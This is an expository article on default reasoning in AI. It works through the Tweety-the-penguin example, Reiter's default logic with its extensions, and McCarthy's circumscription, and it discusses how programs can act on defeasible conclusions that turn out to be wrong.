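# Default rules and their exceptions: the Tweety example and the cost of acting on a wrong assumption

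## Rules with exceptions and the Tweety example

Default reasoning is reasoning with rules that usually hold but have exceptions. "Birds fly" is the standard example. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird will assume that Tweety flies, then drop the assumption on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. In the late 1970s, researchers in artificial intelligence began to build formal logics that let a program reason this way, and Tweety became their stock test case.

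A rule of this kind is called a default rule, or default. It lets us draw a conclusion unless we know something that counts against it. An exception is a case that meets the rule's condition but for which the conclusion is false, such as a penguin. Conclusions that rest on defaults are defeasible, meaning that we may withdraw them when we learn more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines a defeasible argument as one that is rationally compelling but not deductively valid, so its premises may all be true and its conclusion false. Aristotle distinguished generalizations that hold "for the most part" from the exceptionless truths of science. Later logicians worked almost entirely on exceptionless generalizations, and AI researchers inherited their logic.

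### Why "all birds fly" will not do

First-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics, has a ready form for general statements:

∀x (Bird(x) → Flies(x))

A database might contain four sentences: every bird flies, penguins are birds, penguins do not fly, and Tweety is a penguin. From these a program can derive both that Tweety flies and that Tweety does not. In classical logic a contradiction entails every sentence, so this one exception makes the whole database useless, because the program can now prove anything, including that Tweety is a rock.

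Adding an exception for penguins to the rule that birds fly still leaves the rule wrong about ostriches. In *A Bird Can Fly* (1982), John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of AI, wrote that adding one qualification immediately invites many more, "including some that no-one has ever heard of before". Such exceptions can hardly be part of the common sense that every human has about birds, and McCarthy saw little hope for AI if its success depended on finding them all and putting them in a database. The impossibility of listing in advance every condition under which a practical rule fails is called the qualification problem. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had met the same difficulty in the 1960s with plans of action, where a program has to presume that an action will succeed once a short list of prerequisites holds.

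Even a complete list of exceptions would not help much. Before applying the long rule, a program would have to prove that Tweety is not a penguin, is not an ostrich, is not dead, has no wing in a cast, and so on. It knows only that Tweety is a bird, and none of those things follows from that. The program therefore can't use the long rule to conclude anything about Tweety, and going back to the short rule would let it conclude too much. Any child who knew only that Tweety is a bird would immediately say that it flies.

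### Monotonic and nonmonotonic inference

Behind the trouble with this one rule lies a property of classical logic as a whole. Write Γ for a set of premises and Γ ⊢ φ for "φ follows from Γ". Classical inference is monotonic:

if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ φ, for any further premises Δ.

A sentence follows from Γ when it is true in every possible situation in which all of Γ is true. Extra premises can only rule out some of these situations, so the sentence is still true in those that remain. This is exactly right for mathematics. Delgrande points out in *What's in a Default?* that it would be absurd to suggest that learning more about a geometry problem could undo a result already proved.

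Tweety does not fit the pattern:

1. Premises: birds fly (a default); penguins are birds that do not fly; Tweety is a bird.
2. Conclusion: Tweety flies.
3. New premise: Tweety is a penguin.
4. Conclusion: Tweety does not fly, and line 2 is gone.

Reasoning is nonmonotonic when adding a premise can remove a conclusion. Line 3 leaves the premises in line 1 intact, since Tweety is still a bird and birds still generally fly. But line 2 no longer follows, because it depended partly on the lack of any information that made Tweety an exception, and line 3 supplied that information. A classical proof cannot depend on a lack of information, but the new logics allow it in several precisely defined ways. Raymond Reiter's default logic lets a program draw a default's conclusion if it is consistent with everything else the program believes. McCarthy's circumscription has the program assume that as few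 things as possible are exceptional.

### Where the formal work came from

Marvin Minsky of MIT, an opponent of logic in AI, brought defaults into the field with *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974). He proposed that a mind or a program stores what it knows in frames, structures that each describe a stereotyped object or situation and have slots for the details. The slots come filled with default values, which are assumed without specific evidence from the situation. A frame for a chair leads one to expect four legs, a level seat and a back. When an object does not match the frame, the program can look for an explanation before rejecting the frame. Another object may hide a missing leg, and a chair that is far too small may be a toy.

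The same essay has a section arguing against logic as a model of common sense. Minsky criticized any system that separates particular facts from general laws of inference. Nobody had made such a system work with a realistically large number of facts, and Minsky expected the failures to continue whatever formalism people tried, because he thought the separation itself was the problem.

The logicians concluded instead that they needed a better logic. In 1980 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* gave an issue to the new formalisms, which people have come to regard as the field's "coming of age", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001). Reiter's default logic, McCarthy's circumscription and a nonmonotonic logic by Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle all date from that year. In *Circumscription*, McCarthy began with the qualification problem and recalled his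 1960 proposal for a program that would hold its knowledge as sentences and decide what to do by deducing that it should perform a certain act. So McCarthy always meant these conclusions to be ones a program would act on.

Minsky was not persuaded, and in his August 1982 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence he used the bird example to argue against the logicians. McCarthy drafted a reply that same month. This first version of *A Bird Can Fly* lists the exceptions Minsky had in mind, including penguins, ostriches, dead birds and birds with a wing in a cast, and leaves room for others not yet thought of.

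The reply relies on the axiom that a bird can fly if nothing prevents it from flying. McCarthy conceded that this is nearly empty by itself, since with only deduction it amounts to the claim that a bird can fly unless it can't. It gains content from the added assumption that nothing prevents a given bird from flying unless the available facts imply that something does. Each new kind of exception then requires only one more line in the database. A line about dead birds, for example, interferes with the conclusion that Tweety can fly only if there is positive evidence that Tweety is dead.

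This answers an important half of Minsky's challenge, because a programmer no longer has to foresee every exception before the program can conclude anything. The other half, unrecorded exceptions, remains a problem. These are exceptions that hold in the world but do not follow from the information given to the program. If Tweety is one, the program will wrongly conclude that Tweety flies.

The argument over logic continued that fall, when Minsky wrote in *Why People Think Computers Can't* that logical reasoning is better suited to displaying or confirming the results of thinking than to thinking itself. McDermott was a more surprising critic, because he had co-authored one of the 1980 logics. McDermott (1987) counted himself among the "logicists" he was criticizing, and he rejected their unstated premise that a lot of reasoning is deductive or close to it.

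### What "birds fly" can mean

These logics take "birds fly" as an input, and a program can use it even if no one has decided what it means. The sentence has at least four possible meanings, which are wrong in different circumstances.

Jane Terry Nutter's *Defaults Revisited Or "Tell Me If You're Guessing"* (1982) gives a counterexample to the natural assumption that a default rule describes a statistical majority. Reiter himself explained his bird rule this way, as meaning that most birds fly. Most people realize that over half the population is female, yet when they hear of a stranger whose sex nobody has mentioned, they do not typically presume the stranger is a woman. If anything, they presume a man. People do presume that a bird can fly, even though flightless birds (emus, ostriches, kiwis, penguins and every baby bird) are far from negligible in number.

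Nutter gives no figures, but requiring nine cases in ten instead of a bare majority would not rescue the statistical reading. In a second example, she recalls reading that the membership rolls of a New York bakers' union had for years matched the births and deaths in a town in India. She does not vouch for the story, but her point holds even if it is false, because no reasonable person would treat such a match, however exact, as more than a coincidence. A high proportion is therefore not sufficient, and it is not necessary either. Delgrande observes that "birds fly" would still be true if somebody arranged to hold down every bird in existence.

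The numbers don't seem to explain why birds fly. Nutter treats a generalization such as "birds fly" as usually a masked and incomplete causal claim, in this case that most birds fly because the features that mark something as a bird evolved to make flight easier. Delgrande similarly compares the sentence to "planets move in ellipses". No planet traces a perfect ellipse, since other bodies pull on it, but the statement is useful and an astronomer can explain each deviation. On this second reading, flight is a typical trait of birds, and a penguin is a deviation with an explanation. The problem with this reading is the word "normal". A penguin is plainly not a normal bird, yet everyone will conclude that it has feathers because birds have feathers. If only normal birds inherited the traits of birds, we could not draw that conclusion. Presumably every human being is abnormal in some respect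 too.

The third reading treats the rule as a convention of communication rather than a fact about biology. McCarthy's (1984) *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* lists communication first among seven uses of nonmonotonic reasoning. Suppose a customer orders a bird cage and the builder leaves off the top. The customer can refuse to pay, even though nobody told the builder that the bird could fly. If the builder puts a top on and the bird proves to be a penguin, the customer has to pay for the top, because customers are supposed to mention that a bird cannot fly. This convention does not depend on how many birds fly. If nearly all the birds that people ordered cages for were penguins, it would be inefficient but still correct. Databases rely on the same kind of convention. A travel agent who finds no direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk in the listings tells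 the client that there is none, because the listings are understood to be complete.

Finally, "birds fly" can be a policy of guessing that a bird flies when nothing known counts against it. In McCarthy's list, this could fall under rules of conjecture or under policies proper, where the example is Doyle's meeting that will be on Wednesday unless someone explicitly decides otherwise. That example doesn't involve probability either. Delgrande points out that a program guessing this way, if it knew nothing about the birds of Madagascar, would conclude that they all fly. This is a poor description of Madagascar, but the policy might still be sensible, depending on what the guesses are for.

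The readings of the rule have different implications when Tweety turns out to be a penguin. If the rule means that most birds fly, this is one of the errors to be expected. If it describes a typical trait of birds, Tweety's inability to fly needs an explanation. If it is a convention that people mention exceptions, someone failed to mention this one and should bear the expense. If it is a policy for acting on incomplete information, assuming that Tweety flies may still have been the right choice. A program can derive "Tweety flies" by the same steps under all four readings.

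### Brittleness, and acting on the conclusion

AI researchers use the term "brittleness" for a program's failure, without warning, in cases that whoever wrote the rule did not foresee. Minsky (1991) described how a rule that looks general in a toy domain meets more and more exceptions as the domain gets broader. The rule "birds fly" never fails in an aviary stocked with healthy adult canaries. At a veterinary clinic, a program using the same rule will regularly be wrong, and its wrong answers will be worded as confidently as its right ones.

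Default rules solve part of this problem. A recorded exception now leads to the conclusion being withdrawn, where before it produced a contradiction. But defaults may make matters worse when an exception is unrecorded. If a bird's health is unknown, the long rule, with all its conditions spelled out, would give no answer, while the default gives the answer that the bird can fly.

In the October version of *A Bird Can Fly*, the first advantage of logic McCarthy gives is that logical sentences express facts independently of purpose, so the same facts can serve many goals, including goals nobody anticipated. Once "Tweety flies" has been derived, a cage builder can use it to decide whether to add a lid, and a keeper can use it to decide whether to release Tweety from a rooftop. If Tweety is a penguin, the builder wastes some wire, but the keeper loses the bird. The derivation doesn't account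 for this difference, so we need to ask what information a program has, and what it has ignored, when it concludes that Tweety flies and then acts.

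## Reiter's default logic: concluding what is consistent with the known facts

Reiter's default logic specifies what a program checks before it concludes that Tweety flies. *On Reasoning by Default* (1978), the first of Reiter's two attempts, proposed that a program should conclude that a bird flies whenever it fails to deduce that the bird is a penguin, an ostrich or some other listed exception. But what a program fails to deduce can depend on the order in which it tries its rules. If one rule lets a program conclude B when it can't deduce A, and another lets it conclude A when it can't deduce B, whichever rule it tries first will block the other. Reiter called such behavior clearly unacceptable and required that the order make no difference.

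Reiter's 1980 logic does not have that requirement. The same facts and rules may support more than one set of beliefs, and the logic defines exactly which sets qualify.

### The rule and the set of beliefs

A default in this logic has three parts:

prerequisite : justification / conclusion

The rule for birds is

Bird(x) : Flies(x) / Flies(x)

If the program believes that x is a bird, and "x flies" is consistent with everything the program believes, then the program may conclude that x flies. The x is a placeholder, so this line stands for a separate default for each named individual, such as Tweety or Polly. A default can also have several justifications, each of which must be consistent with the program's beliefs.

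In default logic, a "justification" is a sentence that the program must be unable to refute. The term is slightly misleading because a justification in ordinary English is evidence for something, and this sentence needs no support.

A default theory is a pair (W, D). W is a set of ordinary first-order sentences, the "hard" facts that the program takes as certain, and D is a set of defaults. The notation has no place for the reason why someone adopted a rule. Reiter and Criscuolo (1980), in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, had typical traits in mind and, like Nutter, excluded bare majorities. Antoniou (1998), in *A tutorial on default reasoning*, lists a quite different use, which he calls no-risk reasoning. Courts presume that an accused person is innocent even where this is not the likeliest conclusion, because the opposite mistake could be a disaster. In symbols that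 presumption is

Accused(x) : Innocent(x) / Innocent(x)

which has exactly the same form as the rule about birds.

The harder part of the definition concerns the word "consistent". Consistent with what? The facts in W are not enough, as a pair of rules from TU Dresden's *Introduction to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2017) illustrates:

true : Creditworthy / ApproveCredit

true : ¬Creditworthy / ¬Creditworthy

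(A prerequisite of "true" means the rule needs no prerequisite.) A program that works down this list approves the credit, because no known fact counts against the applicant. It then concludes that the applicant is not creditworthy, which contradicts the assumption behind the approval. To rule this out, each justification has to be consistent with the program's final conclusions, and these depend on which defaults it applies.

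Reiter got around the circle by guessing the final set of beliefs and then checking the guess. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, put the check as follows. For any set of sentences S, let Γ(S) be the smallest set U such that

1. W ⊆ U
2. Cn(U) = U, where Cn(U) is everything that follows from U in classical logic
3. for every default A : B₁, …, Bₙ / C in D, if A ∈ U and S ⊬ ¬Bᵢ for every i, then C ∈ U

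A set E is an extension of (W, D) if and only if

E = Γ(E)

An extension is one complete set of beliefs that the facts and defaults together support. To test whether a candidate set E is an extension, we use E only to decide which defaults pass their consistency tests. We discard the defaults that fail and treat the rest as ordinary rules of inference. Then we start again from the hard facts and derive everything we can. If the result is exactly E, then E is an extension, also called a fixed point of Γ because Γ returns it unchanged.

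Γ starts again from the facts, which keeps out unsupported beliefs. Suppose the program knows only that Tweety is a bird, and consider a belief set in which Tweety doesn't fly. The set contains the facts and is closed under logic. It even respects the bird rule, because the rule doesn't apply to a set containing "Tweety does not fly". But that belief can't be derived from the facts, so Γ does not return the set and it isn't an extension.

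In the credit example the only extension is the one in which the applicant is not creditworthy and the program approves nothing.

### Tweety, worked through

Let D contain only the bird rule, and let the hard facts be

W₁ = { Bird(Tweety), ∀x (Penguin(x) → Bird(x)), ∀x (Penguin(x) → ¬Flies(x)) }

Reiter proved that every extension consists of the hard facts, the conclusions of some of the defaults, and whatever follows from these. With one bird and one rule, that leaves two candidates:

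S₁ = Cn(W₁)

S₂ = Cn(W₁ ∪ {Flies(Tweety)})

The guess S₁ doesn't contain ¬Flies(Tweety), so the bird rule passes its test. Since Tweety is a bird, the rule yields Flies(Tweety), and Γ(S₁) = S₂. S₁ is not an extension because it leaves out something the program should have concluded. S₂ doesn't contain ¬Flies(Tweety) either, so the rule again yields Flies(Tweety), and Γ(S₂) = S₂. S₂ is the only extension, and in it Tweety flies.

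Then someone adds that Tweety is a penguin:

W₂ = W₁ ∪ {Penguin(Tweety)}

The candidates are now Cn(W₂) and Cn(W₂ ∪ {Flies(Tweety)}). The hard facts entail ¬Flies(Tweety), so both candidates contain it, and the second is inconsistent. The bird rule therefore fails its test in both cases, and Γ returns Cn(W₂) each time. That makes Cn(W₂) the only extension, and in it Tweety doesn't fly. Brewka and colleagues run the same calculation for professors, who normally teach, and department chairs, who never do.

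So the program withdraws its conclusion without anyone deleting or editing anything. If the line about penguins were another default ("penguins typically don't fly") instead of a hard fact, the theory would have two extensions, one for each rule.

In the first calculation, S₂ contains Flies(Tweety) and the fact that no penguin flies, so it also contains ¬Penguin(Tweety). As a side effect, a program whose only information about Tweety is that it is a bird concludes that Tweety is not a penguin. It likewise concludes that Tweety is not an ostrich or a dead bird if W states that those do not fly.

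### Writing down an exception

The simplest way to record an exception is to leave the bird rule unchanged and add a fact such as ∀x (Penguin(x) → ¬Flies(x)) for each kind of flightless bird. Each added fact has to hold without exception. This is safe for penguins, but not for birds that a veterinary clinic has just admitted. Adding "patients never fly" would be another overgeneralization, since some patients can fly and some can't.

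What the author wants here is to stop the program from concluding that a patient flies, without having it conclude the opposite. That takes a different rule:

Bird(x) : Flies(x) ∧ ¬Patient(x) / Flies(x)

A default is normal if its justification is the same as its conclusion, as in the original bird rule. It is semi-normal if its justification is the conclusion plus a further condition, as in this rule. Once Tweety is known to be a patient, the justification fails, and the program concludes neither that Tweety flies nor that Tweety doesn't.

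Reiter at first maintained that all naturally occurring defaults are normal. Reiter and Criscuolo withdrew this claim because it holds only for rules considered one at a time. In their example, high school dropouts are typically adults, and adults are typically employed. Together, these rules let a program conclude that a given dropout has a job. The program should not draw that conclusion, but it should not treat it as a fact that dropouts are unemployed either. The remedy is to add "and is not a dropout" to the justification of the employment rule.

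Writing a default takes much more work than stating a hard fact, because each new exception requires the author to find and revise an old rule. In first-order logic, adding a true sentence to a true database leaves the database true. Default theories lack this property, so a new default that is correct by itself may combine with old ones to produce an absurd conclusion. Reiter and Criscuolo suggested a maintenance program that would look for pairs of rules that might clash and prompt the designer to decide what to assume about the cases they share. That seems sensible, but a person would still have to do much of the work of foreseeing exceptions.

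They also had a way to avoid some semi-normal rules, by splitting the bird rule in two:

Bird(x) : ¬Patient(x) / ¬Patient(x)

Bird(x) ∧ ¬Patient(x) : Flies(x) / Flies(x)

Here the program explicitly concludes that Tweety isn't a patient and then uses that conclusion. Both rules are normal. This method requires "birds typically aren't patients" to be a reasonable default, and sometimes the corresponding default is unreasonable. To keep a program from concluding that a 21-year-old is married because adults typically are, we would need the default "adults are typically not 21 years old". Reiter and Criscuolo doubted that anyone would put that into a database.

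### Consistent with what the program believes

Antoniou's *A Tutorial on Default Logics* uses the German football rule that a match takes place unless there is snow in the stadium. Written as a default, the rule lets the organizers assume the match will take place as long as they have no information about snow. They can then sell tickets and call the match off later if there is snow.

That is the whole attraction of the method, and it is also where the method goes wrong. The condition on the bird rule is

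S ⊬ ¬Flies(Tweety)

which concerns what one can derive from a set of sentences. Tweety, the actual animal, does not come into it. Nor does the condition require anyone to have looked for evidence. A database that a zoologist spent ten years compiling and one that a student typed in over lunch pass the test equally well if neither of them mentions penguins.

If Tweety is a penguin but the program has not been given that fact, every sentence in W₁ is still true and the bird rule is still as good as before. The calculation is therefore the same as above, and the program concludes Flies(Tweety), which is false. It also concludes ¬Penguin(Tweety), the negation of the fact that would have corrected the error.

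| What Tweety is | What W contains about Tweety | Does W entail ¬Flies(Tweety)? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A canary | Bird | No | Flies (true) |
| A penguin | Bird | No | Flies (false) |
| A penguin | Bird, penguin | Yes | Does not fly (true) |
| A canary | Bird, penguin (a clerical error) | Yes | Does not fly (false) |

The first two rows differ only in the animal and in whether the conclusion is true. Applying the rule more carefully cannot distinguish them, because a case with an unrecorded exception passes the consistency test just as a case with no exception does.

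Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński argue in *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning* that Reiter set out to formalize "most birds fly" but, without noticing, formalized a different statement, "if x is a bird, and it is consistent with the available information that x flies, then x flies". The second statement is partly about the database, and either statement can be true when the other is false. If 90 of the 100 birds in an aviary are penguins and the database lists all 90, most of the birds don't fly, yet Reiter's rule makes no mistakes. If one bird in a thousand is a penguin and nobody has recorded it, nearly all the birds fly, but the rule is wrong about the penguin.

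So the rule's reliability depends on how complete the records of exceptions are, not on how rare exceptions are. Denecker and colleagues conclude that if Reiter's rule is read as a claim about the world, each step of the inference is valid, and the false conclusion comes from the false premise that every bird not known to be flightless can fly. In their view, whoever put the rule into the database asserted that premise.

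In *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, Reiter (1979) describes default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may well modify or reject. The earlier paper gives the example of a travel program that assumes by default that a customer starts from Palo Alto, plans a trip, and then learns that the customer is in Los Angeles. Reiter's remedy is to store with every conclusion the assumptions behind it, so that the program can find and delete whatever depended on Palo Alto. This works well for a plan, which is only a set of sentences, but it would not recover money spent on a ticket, and the program cannot correct the plan until it learns where the customer is.

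### The two arms

In the penguin example the program lacked a piece of information. A default theory can also go wrong with the relevant information sitting in W, as Poole, in *What the Lottery Paradox Tells Us About Default Reasoning*, demonstrated with an example about a man called Matt. By default, people's arms are usable, and a broken arm is an exception:

true : UsableLeft ∧ ¬BrokenLeft / UsableLeft

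true : UsableRight ∧ ¬BrokenRight / UsableRight

If we know nothing about Matt, we conclude that both arms are usable. If we know that the left arm is broken, the first rule fails and we conclude nothing about that arm. So far so good. Now suppose we remember seeing Matt with a broken arm but can't remember which one it was:

W = { BrokenLeft ∨ BrokenRight }

Does W refute "the left arm is usable and not broken"? No, because the broken arm may be the right one. So the program concludes that the left arm is usable. Does anything it now believes refute "the right arm is usable and not broken"? Again no, because the broken arm may be the left one. The program concludes that the right arm is usable as well. The set

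E = Cn({ BrokenLeft ∨ BrokenRight, UsableLeft, UsableRight })

is a fixed point, and it is the only one. The program knows that one of Matt's arms is broken and concludes that both are usable. Poole calls this "definitely a bug", and it is hard to disagree.

This happens because the program checks each justification separately. "The left arm isn't broken" and "the right arm isn't broken" are each compatible with the facts, but not together. When the justification ¬BrokenLeft passes, the program adds the conclusion UsableLeft to its beliefs but doesn't record that it assumed ¬BrokenLeft.

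This happens because the exception appears only inside the justifications. Adding the hard facts that a broken left arm isn't usable and a broken right arm isn't usable fixes the problem. The program can then derive from UsableLeft that the left arm isn't broken, so the right arm must be. The right arm therefore isn't usable, which blocks the other rule. The side effect that led the program to conclude that Tweety isn't a penguin is useful here, because it makes the program derive the consequences of what it has assumed.

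Testing rules one at a time can also make a program miss reasonable conclusions. Denecker and colleagues give the defaults that most Swedes are blond and most Japanese have black hair, and a man named Boris who is either Swedish or Japanese. It seems reasonable to conclude that Boris has blond or black hair. Reiter's logic doesn't support this conclusion, because a rule applies only if its own prerequisite is established, and the program can establish neither "Boris is a Swede" nor "Boris is Japanese". Someone would have to write a third rule for people who are Swedish or Japanese.

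### Repairs, and what they break

The obvious repair for the arms example is to test the justifications together. Torsten Schaub's constrained default logic, which Antoniou describes in the 1998 tutorial, requires the facts, the conclusions and all the justifications used so far to form one consistent set. After the program applies the rule for the left arm, "the left arm isn't broken" remains in that set, and the program can no longer apply the rule for the right arm. This gives two extensions, with one usable arm in each. Both imply that at least one of Matt's arms is usable, which is roughly what a sensible person would conclude.

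Antoniou also gives an example where requiring joint consistency is wrong. Someone packing for a trip follows two rules: if the weather may be bad, take a sweater, and if the weather may be good, take a swimsuit. With no forecast, a cautious traveler packs both. Reiter's logic allows this, but under joint consistency the traveler can pack only one, because bad weather and good weather contradict each other.

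Joint consistency also rules out any default that applies only when the program doesn't know something. Consider

true : Penguin(Tweety), ¬Penguin(Tweety) / AskTheKeeper

Under this rule, a program asks whether Tweety is a penguin when neither "Tweety is a penguin" nor its negation follows from its beliefs. In constrained default logic the rule can never apply, because its two justifications contradict each other. In Reiter's logic the rule can apply, but only if the author has written the penguin exception into the justification of the bird rule. If the author has instead stated as a fact that penguins never fly, the program concludes that Tweety flies, infers that Tweety isn't a penguin, and therefore doesn't ask.

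Other repairs make the assumption itself a belief. When Poole's program Theorist concludes that Tweety flies, it also concludes that Tweety isn't an emu. The pair of normal rules that Reiter and Criscuolo used to avoid semi-normal ones has the same effect. In Matt's case, these rules make the program conclude that one arm isn't broken before it can conclude that the arm is usable, and it follows that the other arm is broken.

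But Poole found that programs that accept their default assumptions as true run into the lottery paradox. Each ticket in a large lottery will almost certainly lose, so it seems reasonable to believe of each one that it will lose, but anyone who believes this of every ticket believes that no ticket will win. Poole's version for birds starts with a database that lists every kind of bird. Tweety presumably flies, and so isn't an emu or a penguin. Someone building a cage for Tweety has to assume some size, presumably an ordinary one for a bird, which excludes hummingbirds. Tweety presumably nests above the ground, which excludes sandpipers. If every kind except the canary is unusual in some respect, the program concludes that Tweety is a canary. If we then add that canaries are unusually bright in color, no kind of bird is left, so at least one of the assumptions has to be dropped. One of the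 resulting extensions drops the assumption that Tweety flies. A program that accepts only what all extensions share can therefore no longer conclude that Tweety flies, even though the added statement concerns only the color of canaries.

Poole thought that in a large enough database it would be normal for every subclass to be exceptional in some way. The same problem can arise without a large database, as in law. If everyone is presumed innocent but a crime has certainly taken place, somebody is an exception. Poole objected to a program that can't conclude that a Judge Jones is innocent, only that either the judge or Jack the Ripper is.

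Poole also proved that no repair will give everything one might want. A system of default reasoning cannot have all four of these properties:

1. If "p's are q's" is a default and all we know about c is that it is a p, the system concludes that c is a q.
2. If it concludes a and concludes b, it concludes "a and b".
3. It can represent "or" statements, and it accepts any defaults that do not directly conflict.
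4. It never concludes something known to be false.

To prove this, let the defaults be that p's are q₁'s, that p's are q₂'s, and so on up to qₙ, and let it be a fact that nothing is all n of these. Suppose we know only that c is a p. By the first property, the system concludes each of q₁(c), …, qₙ(c). By the second, it concludes their conjunction, which contradicts the fact. In Reiter's logic, which property is lost depends on how one uses the extensions. A program that accepts whatever appears in at least one extension loses the second property, and may predict both that Tweety flies and that Tweety doesn't. A program that accepts only what appears in every extension loses the first.

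The broken-arms and lottery examples have nearly the same structure, but people want different answers in the two cases. Poole took this as a sign that researchers did not yet understand what they were formalizing. That may be too pessimistic. Delgrande and Schaub later showed how to translate the main variants, including constrained default logic, back into Reiter's original logic, so an author can use joint testing without giving up the original. The author must still decide which rules need joint testing, and that depends on whether they are about broken arms or about packing.

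### Where the logic gives no answer

If all the defaults in a theory are normal, the theory always has at least one extension. This is because the justification and the conclusion of a normal default are the same sentence, so a program that applies the rule adds to its beliefs what it has just tested. As long as it adds only consistent conclusions, no later step can undermine an earlier test. For the same reason, adding normal defaults to a normal theory never destroys an extension, though it may enlarge one or create others. New facts can still overturn conclusions drawn by default.

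Other theories may have no extension at all. The shortest example is the single default true : ¬a / a. If a isn't among the beliefs, the rule applies and puts it there. If a is among them, the rule fails and nothing else supports a. That looks like a rule nobody would write, but semi-normal defaults can produce the same effect with rules that are sensible one by one. The Dresden course has a set of three, which one can read as a party invitation. Anna comes unless Bob does, Bob comes unless Carla does, and Carla comes unless Anna does:

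true : Anna ∧ ¬Bob / Anna

true : Bob ∧ ¬Carla / Bob

true : Carla ∧ ¬Anna / Carla

If Anna comes, Carla stays away. Bob then comes, so Anna doesn't. Starting with Bob, Carla or nobody also leads to a contradiction. There is no fixed point, so there is no acceptable set of beliefs about the party or anything else in the database.

Whether this is a defect is a matter of taste, and Antoniou sets out both views. One can blame whoever wrote the rules, as one blames a programmer rather than the language for a bug. Or one can want a logic that still works when the rules contain mistakes, especially when they come from many sources that are each reasonable on their own. Schaub's logic and another variant, by Witold Łukaszewicz, guarantee an extension for every theory.

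Computation is a more serious limit. In first-order logic, if a sentence follows from a set of premises, a systematic search for a proof will eventually find one. If the sentence doesn't follow, the search may run forever, and no algorithm can tell in every case that it will. To conclude by default that Tweety flies, a program has to establish that ¬Flies(Tweety) does not follow from its beliefs. No general procedure exists for this, and Reiter pointed out in 1978 that there may be no algorithm to determine whether a given default applies. In propositional logic, which has no quantifiers, the problem is solvable but still hard. Deciding whether a theory has an extension is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, according to *Uniform semantic treatment of default and autoepistemic logics*. Computer scientists believe that such problems are harder than even the hard ones in the class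 NP.

A program therefore has to settle for an incomplete consistency check, and Reiter and Criscuolo noticed that the direction of the search makes a large difference. If the program assumes that Tweety flies and looks for a contradiction, it derives that Tweety is not a penguin, not an ostrich, not dead, and so on for every exception it has stored. If it starts from "Tweety is a bird" and follows only the exceptionless facts that lead on from there, it encounters very few of these exceptions. When that search doesn't reach "does not fly", the program can assume that Tweety flies without checking whether Tweety is a penguin.

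Since even this search may not end, they proposed cutting it off at some distance r. If the program finds no chain of r or fewer steps from Tweety to "does not fly", it is "a good bet" that Tweety's flying is consistent with the facts. But the program can miss a recorded exception if the chain of facts leading to it is longer than r. Increasing r makes the program miss fewer exceptions but run more slowly. To choose r, a programmer has to know how much a missed exception would matter, and a default has no place for that information.

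## McCarthy's circumscription: assuming as few exceptions as possible

Circumscription has no special kind of rule for defaults. The author of a database writes "birds fly" as an ordinary first-order sentence with one extra condition:

∀x (Bird(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → Flies(x))

Ab, the abnormality predicate, marks exceptional things, so the sentence means that every bird that isn't abnormal flies. By itself this is no more help than the long rule, because a program told only that Tweety is a bird can't prove that Tweety isn't abnormal. Circumscription lets the program draw that conclusion by assuming that the set of abnormal things is as small as the facts permit.

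### Minimal models

A model of some facts is a possible situation in which they are all true. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Defaults*, use a database with two birds, one of which doesn't fly:

Bird(Tweety), Bird(Chilly), ¬Flies(Chilly), Tweety ≠ Chilly

Chilly is abnormal in every model of these facts and the bird rule, because a bird that isn't abnormal flies. The models differ over Tweety. If we ignore everything except the two birds, there are three possibilities:

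| Does Tweety fly? | Abnormal things |
|---|---|
| Yes | Chilly |
| Yes | Chilly and Tweety |
| No | Chilly and Tweety |

Classical logic considers all three models, so it leaves open whether Tweety flies. Circumscription discards a model if the same individuals could still satisfy the facts with some of its abnormal things made normal and nothing else made abnormal. This leaves only the top row. McCarthy called the remaining models "minimal", and a sentence follows by circumscription if it is true in all of them, so the program concludes that Tweety flies. If someone then adds ¬Flies(Tweety), only the bottom row fits the facts, and the program no longer draws that conclusion.

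"Small" here refers to containment, not counting. If one model makes only Polly abnormal and another makes both Tweety and Chilly abnormal, neither set of abnormal individuals contains the other, so both models may be minimal. Circumscription doesn't rank models by their number of exceptions or estimate how likely those exceptions are.

### The formula

Let A(Ab, Flies) stand for the bird rule and the four facts joined by "and". The circumscription of Ab, with Flies free to vary, is

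A(Ab, Flies) ∧ ∀ab′ ∀flies′ [ A(ab′, flies′) ∧ ∀x (ab′(x) → Ab(x)) → ∀x (Ab(x) → ab′(x)) ]

This formula means that the facts are true, and that removing anything from the set of abnormal things would make at least one fact false, no matter which things we count as flying.

The formula belongs to second-order logic, because ab′ and flies′ range over sets of individuals and not just over individuals. To get a conclusion out of it, we have to choose the two sets. Let the new abnormal set contain only Chilly, and let everything except Chilly fly:

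ab′(x) ≡ x = Chilly

flies′(x) ≡ x ≠ Chilly

The facts are still true under this choice, and Chilly was abnormal already. The formula therefore yields

∀x (Ab(x) → x = Chilly)

Tweety isn't Chilly, so Tweety isn't abnormal, and by the bird rule Tweety flies.

Choosing the sets takes some foresight. McCarthy called picking the flying things "wishful thinking", since one writes down the fliers one hopes to end up with. Mott, in *Default non-monotonic logic*, reports an objection by Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott that this only confirms conclusions someone already has in mind. McCarthy ran a similar proof about ostriches in EKL, an interactive theorem prover. It took 21 steps, and a person chose the sets. EKL couldn't perform a circumscription, so McCarthy had to enter the formula as an assumption. He acknowledged that no reasoning program yet used the method.

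### Why flying must vary, and why the names matter

Suppose we drop flies′ from the formula, so that we compare two models only if the same things fly in both. The bottom row of the table is then no longer ruled out, because making Tweety normal would require making Tweety fly, and the models we compare must now agree on what flies. The top row also remains, so the program can't conclude whether Tweety flies. It can conclude only that the abnormal things are exactly the birds that don't fly.

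McCarthy's 1980 definition compared models in this way, with every predicate fixed except the one to be minimized, so it could not yield the standard conclusion about Tweety from the rule as written above. McCarthy ran into this problem while answering Minsky. *A Bird Can Fly* first avoids it by leaving the bird rule out of the minimization and considering only the list of obstacles to flight. It then settles on letting "can fly" vary, which allows the program to take all the facts into account. The draft's abstract says that circumscription needed improvements before it could handle the example properly, so Minsky's criticism of the logic led to a better version of it.

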